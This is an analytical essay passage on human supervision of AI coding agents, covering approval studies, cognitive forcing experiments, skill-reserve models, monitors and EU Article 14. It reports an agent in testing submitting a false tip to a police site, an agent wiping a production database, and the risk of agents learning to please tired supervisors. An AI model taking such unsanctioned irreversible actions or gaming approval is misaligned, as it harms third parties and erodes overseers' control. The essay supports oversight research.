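People seem to vary their checking with the stakes. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration, while another, whose code formed part of a larger system, approved every line. Many also put effort in at the start, agreeing a plan with the agent and dividing the work into pieces small enough to test. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans it proposes. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than caught errors, but a plan determines much of what follows, so it makes sense to check it closely.

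Fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, where a turn is one continuous stretch of work. Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they supervise, letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

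That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of vigilance. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt, so switching off approvals would raise the number of interruptions even if people paid no more attention than before. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had what they needed. People who found the agent frustrating may also have given up long before their 750th session. The data don't show how many errors users let through, so we can't tell whether the new style of supervision is better or worse.

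The best argument for light supervision is that most mistakes can be undone. In the same study, only 0.8% of the actions taken by agents running on Anthropic's models appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). Anthropic had Claude judge this from limited context, so the figure is rough, but it still amounts to about 8,000 of the roughly one million actions in the sample.

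One irreversible action took place during a test in which Anthropic asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

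Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of unintended action, and describes the impact of the cases the company had found as minimal. The outcome in Philadelphia was harmless. But nobody can take back a message once someone else has received it, and noticing it after 81 days is much less useful than noticing it after one. Reviewing such actions afterwards is a poor substitute for stopping them beforehand. This was a single incident in a company's own tests, so it is weak evidence of how well ordinary users supervise their agents.

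Selective checking also depends on choosing the right things to check, and participants' confidence in the experiment was a poor guide to that. Only one in 12 fixed the defect in the timetable task, compared with nine in 12 in the billing task, yet average confidence was similar, at 4.08 and 4.50 out of 5. A person can reasonably skip a check when a mistake would do little harm, since the harm is often easy to foresee, but skipping it because the work looks fine is much riskier.

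Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked each solution. Those who fixed one silent defect but missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on average, for the solution whose defect they fixed. People may therefore have some sense of when they have checked less than usual, even if they can't tell whether they checked enough.

### The missing comparisons

Nobody has yet tested whether people supervise worse as agents get better. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, but offer no measurements. A software company could test this by randomly assigning each of its developers an agent that gets either one in five changes wrong or one in 50. After two months, everyone would review changes containing the same planted bugs, which the company would block from release. If developers with the less reliable agent caught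 40% of the bugs and the others caught 25%, a study with about 150 developers in each group, each reviewing one bug, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers could test whether handing the work to an agent is itself the problem by giving the same faulty code to three groups of reviewers. One group would believe an agent wrote it, another would believe a colleague did, and the third would write their own version before reviewing it. If the third group caught many more bugs, that would support Bainbridge's view that people need to do the work to understand it. If all three groups did equally badly, the problem would be reviewing code, no matter who wrote it.

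Researchers have barely studied handbacks, in which an agent returns an unfinished job to a person. An experimenter could stop an agent at the same point in a job each time and measure how long people take to finish the job correctly. The experiment would compare people who had watched the agent, people who had been doing something else, and people who started the job from scratch. If the second group took longer than the third, the agent's partial work would have slowed them down overall.

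Researchers with no product to sell need to repeat the approval study on projects that the developers care about. Companies that make agents could also compare each user's approvals and interruptions with the changes that the user later had to undo, to see whether users who interrupt more let fewer mistakes through.

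## How AI agents could be supervised better

An AI agent can usually wait for its supervisor, which a car at 120 km/h can't. Four features of agents affect how well the answers developed for cars and aircraft carry over:

- *People can pause most agents.* An agent that stops for an hour while someone reads its work usually loses only time.
- *People can undo many actions.* A company can restore an earlier version of a file, but it can't recall an email.
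- *One person may supervise several agents.* Someone with six agents can give each of them ten minutes an hour.
- *The work may be beyond the supervisor.* More time doesn't help a reviewer who wouldn't recognise the mistake.

There is less need for a quick human response when an agent can be paused and its actions undone. Keeping supervisors ready to take over is harder when they oversee several agents or tasks beyond their own skill.

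### Keeping the supervisor ready

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent takes attention, up-to-date knowledge of what it is doing, and enough skill to judge the result. They think long use of AI weakens all three, so people approve more and question less. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train on them, so the next agent may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

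The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues has no experiments of its own, and parts of its claim have much better support than others. Anthropic's study of its coding agent found that people refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but there is no comparable evidence that months of supervising make people worse at judging work. Some of the research the paper cites is about using AI rather than supervising it, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot.

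Their proposals include:

- *Deliberate friction.* Supervisors record their own view before seeing the agent's, or say what assumption an approval rests on.
- *Interfaces that restore understanding.* The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents the related changes together.
- *Rotation.* People switch between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI, and take enforced breaks.
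- *Skill practice.* People regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- *Planted errors.* The company inserts known mistakes to see whether supervisors catch them. A miss can trigger a break or retraining.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that recording how well people supervise is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the records for other purposes. They also want companies to stop rewarding supervisors for how much work they approve.

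Friction, which makes people think before they can accept a suggestion, has the most experimental evidence. Researchers call such measures *cognitive forcing functions*. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some people saw each suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they could see it. The analysis covered 199 people.

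| | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found it overall |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion with explanation | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion with forcing | 27% | 57% |
| No AI | 49% | 42% |

Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had never seen the bad suggestion. The nearly equal overall scores also imply that forcing lowered scores when the AI was right. If people with forcing scored 27% on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and 57% overall, they must have scored about 67% on the rest, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

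That gap could be due to chance. If it is real, it matters more as the AI improves. If ten out of 1,000 suggestions were wrong, forcing would lead people to get about two more of the bad cases right, but about 50 more of the good ones wrong. That might be worthwhile before deleting a customer's data, but not for routine edits.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested tasks closer to an agent's work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. In the study, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

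People asked to examine assumptions judged the work more accurately than those asked what-if questions, but not measurably more accurately than those asked no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, the odds of an accurate judgement were 55% lower with assumption questions than with none.

Adjusting the results exactly reverses the raw ranking of the four groups. Adjustment should change little when researchers assign people to groups in turn, as they did here, so a coding mistake seems more likely than a real reversal. If so, the adjusted analysis would actually favour the assumption questions. As published, the study can't show whether the questions help.

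Where to put the friction is also uncertain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding it at the point where programmers accept a suggestion, and targeting those who already know what they want and are accepting suggestions quickly. The idea comes from a study of 20 programmers using a code-suggestion assistant, and the guide says it is untested for changes an agent makes itself.

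There is less evidence on interfaces. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with a redesigned display of the agent's steps. With so few people, the true benefit could be very large or close to zero. Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of rotation or skill practice for people who supervise agents. The closest support comes from the flight-simulator research of the 1990s, in which a period of manual control helped people catch later failures.

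Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that its user is expected to authorise. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Feedback on past work may help them adapt, as it seemed to in the coding-agent experiment.

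Better explanations and records may solve part of the problem, but people need attention and skill to use an explanation, and explanations can be wrong. The meal experiment supports these concerns, since people with explanations did worst when the AI was wrong.

The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such AI, and that training AI on human approval would teach it the preferences of tired supervisors. But the objection would still hold for imperfect agents if their errors were rare enough to make up for worse supervision.

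### How much skill to keep in reserve

Practice costs money, so a company has to decide how much is enough. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker that sometimes becomes unavailable. The model works as follows:

1. Reviewers draw on three sources of evidence: what anyone could see (*B*), what their own skill adds (*K*) and what the checker adds (*C*).
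2. The square root of *B* + *K* + *C* measures how clearly faulty work stands out from good work, in standard deviations.
3. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of good work, they detect a share Φ(√(*B* + *K* + *C*) − 1.645) of the errors, where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below that point.
4. Some skill fades in each period. Practice and training replace it, but only from the next period.
5. The organisation chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its costs plus the expected harm from missed errors.

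For example, with *B* = 0.25, *K* = 2.46 and *C* = 6.25, the square root is 2.99 and reviewers catch 91% of errors. If the checker fails, *C* drops to zero, the square root falls to 1.65 and they catch 50%.

With a much better checker (*C* = 16), even reviewers with no special skill would catch about 99%. Extra skill then adds almost nothing while the checker works, so a cost-conscious organisation stops paying for most of it. Gan and Gan's simulations give these results:

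| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Averaged over working and disrupted periods, the organisation with the strongest checker still misses the smallest share of errors, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. But during disruptions it misses 41.3%, while the one with the weakest checker misses 23.0%.

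An organisation that can't accept that weakness could set a minimum skill level for its staff. In the simulation, requiring staff to always have enough skill to catch half the errors without the checker raises costs by about 15% for the organisation with the strongest checker. Retraining staff after the checker fails comes too late. If they lose 10% of their skill per period and training takes four periods to help, they need to start with 1/0.9³ = 1.37 times the required skill.

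All of these figures depend on the numbers Gan and Gan chose. The model also assumes that reviewers and checker contribute separate evidence, which is false if they overlook the same kinds of mistake. It assumes, too, that the organisation foresees the loss of skill and notices when the checker stops working. If the checker failed unnoticed, people would keep relying on it. If reviewers are allowed to reject very little good work, skill and a weak checker can reinforce each other, so a better checker does not always make skill less valuable.

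Companies could measure the reserve directly by planting errors in work otherwise known to be good and testing how well reviewers catch them with and without the checker. Gan and Gan also suggest borrowing from the US rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to stay active. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume.

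Besides human skill, Gan and Gan list a second checker, a delay and a suspension of the service as possible reserves. Reviewers can also catch more errors by rejecting more work. If staff at the organisation with the strongest checker accepted a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of a disruption instead of 21.5%. A company whose agent can safely wait may need only a small reserve of reviewers.

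### Doing without a timely human response

Four measures reduce the need for someone to notice a problem in time. The case for them here is based on reasoning about how they work, and the only test results are from some tests of automated monitoring.

A system can make an agent's actions reversible by giving it a copy to work on or by keeping the old version of whatever it changes. This uses storage and adds some delay, and restoring an old version can destroy newer work. If a shop takes 200 orders an hour and backs up its database once a day, restoring the last backup could erase up to 4,800 orders. A backup also doesn't help once private information has reached the wrong person.

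Supervisors can restrict an agent's permissions so that it can read everything it needs but change only certain files, or can draft emails but not send them. Someone has to set these limits and keep them up to date. If the limits are too tight, the agent keeps asking for exceptions, and people start approving the requests without reading them.

*Automatic stops.* A rule or a second AI model halts the agent when something looks wrong, such as an attempt to delete more than 1,000 records. False alarms interrupt good work, and stopping halfway through a job can leave the work in a broken state, so the system needs a safe state to return to.

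In Anthropic's approval study, an automatic classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. But people can still help. In an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025), cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, sending people only the cases that a monitoring model had flagged raised the detection rate by about 15%, with the false alarm rate held at 1%.

Someone other than the agent could write tests from the original requirements. If an agent gets five changes in 100 wrong and the tests catch 80% of errors, one bad change gets through. If the tests omit the same cases the agent overlooked, all five get through. Devising tests the agent wouldn't have thought of takes time.

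Under this approach, a supervisor still has a lot to do, but mostly before and after the agent runs. The supervisor decides what the agent may access or change, what should stop it and how to undo any damage. This work takes skill but seldom has to be done within seconds.

### Leaving the person in charge of the work

A person can also keep the job and delegate small pieces of it, but it is hard to decide how small the pieces should be. In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), six of eight users said they were unsure when to check an agent even though they could take control of its screen. One would rather do the task than check every step. The paper bases the timing of checks on the agent's accuracy and the time it takes to check, diagnose, correct and redo the work.

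Suppose a job has 50 steps of one minute each, and the agent gets 2% of them wrong. Each check costs the supervisor two minutes to stop other work and pick up the thread, and always finds an error if there is one. Everything after the first error since the last check has to be redone. Ignoring mistakes in the redone steps, the time lost is roughly:

| When the supervisor checks | Interruptions | Redone work | Total |
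|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 100 minutes | 1 minute | 101 minutes |
| After every ten steps | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Only at the end | 2 minutes | 19 minutes | 21 minutes |

Moderately small pieces save the most time in these calculations. A check before any irreversible step is worth adding regardless of the table's results, because nobody can undo a deletion that has no backup. The calculations assume that checks work, so they show how to save time but not whether people will catch more errors.

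Checking everything can be discouraging as well as slow. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The participants wanted to contribute something of their own, for example by making sure borderline answers got a fair mark. The workshops don't show whether this would make them better at finding errors.

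An agent can instead support work that the person does. A programmer might write a change and have the agent look for cases the change doesn't handle. One version of the meal experiment resembles this, because people chose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion. They did not do measurably better than people who had to wait for the suggestion or click to see it. The trials of AI in learning offer weak support for this approach, since people who asked for explanations did better afterwards than those who delegated the work.

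A person who does most of the work finishes more slowly, gets little of the benefit of an agent, and can't run six agents at once.

### One database change, three ways

Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 news report of an agent that wiped a *production database*, the live database a business depends on. A mistake there affects customers immediately, but a less obvious failure is harder for a supervisor to catch.

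Suppose an online shop asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records. The agent finds 20,000 pairs with the same name and address and proposes to merge them. In 1% of the pairs, the records belong to different people, such as a father and son with the same name. The merge would run without an error message, and the son could then see his father's orders.

If the shop relies on a ready supervisor, the agent pauses before changing anything. The supervisor first writes down what should count as a duplicate, then compares this with the agent's rule and reads a random sample of the pairs. If 1% of the pairs are wrongly matched, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The supervisor still has to recognise the error. Two records with the same name and address look like duplicates unless the supervisor thinks to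 compare birth dates, so these steps are most useful if they prompt that comparison.

To avoid relying on the supervisor to respond in time, the shop has the agent work on a copy of the database, without permission to delete records. An independent test rejects any pair of records with different birth dates. The live system makes approved merges in batches, keeps the original records for a month and stops merging if customers start reporting missing or unfamiliar orders. The supervisor sets this up and decides which merges to reverse. The shop also needs a way to separate individual pairs, because restoring the whole database would erase new orders. Separating a pair does not undo the disclosure of what the son has already seen.

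If the human stays in control, a database engineer writes the merging rule and runs it in 40 batches of 500 pairs. The agent finds candidates, points out odd ones and answers questions. The engineer has to think about what makes two records the same customer, and may therefore remember that a father and son can look like one person in the data.

For this job, the copy and the stored originals should come first, because they take little effort and don't depend on anyone's attention. The supervisor's time is best spent on the merging rule, because one good question about it could prevent all 200 bad merges, while reading pairs one by one would take days.

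### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as *automation bias*
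- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include employment, education and credit assessment, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The original date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. An agent that screens job applicants could well be covered, but one that merges a shop's customer records probably isn't.

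Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a stricter standard to compare this with. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and give five conditions for it to work:

| Condition | What Article 14 asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The right information is available | Overseers can monitor the system | How much they can follow, and how fast |
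| Overseers notice the warning signs | They can detect anomalies and know about automation bias | Whether they still notice after 50 harmless cases |
| They interpret the signs correctly | They can interpret the output | How they keep the necessary expertise |
| They are able to act | They can override or reverse the output | Their workload and incentives |
| A useful intervention exists | They can stop the system safely | Harm already done |

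The weakest part is the duty to keep people aware of automation bias. Telling people about a weakness may not be enough, since the Volvo drivers who crashed had taken a class on their car's limits. Another article of the Act requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As Gan and Gan point out, it doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

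Gaube and colleagues tried the framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not on AI agents. They used it to find gaps, such as two overseers in the hiring case who might each leave a problem to the other, but did not test whether using it reduces harm. They also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several AI systems interact, and that such systems may need guardrails before deployment.

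Article 14 allows companies to build safeguards into the system, which could include restricted permissions and automatic stops. But these can't replace the overseer, because the law still requires that a person can understand the system and intervene. Regulators could check this by asking companies for the results of planted-error tests, which would show how many mistakes overseers catch.
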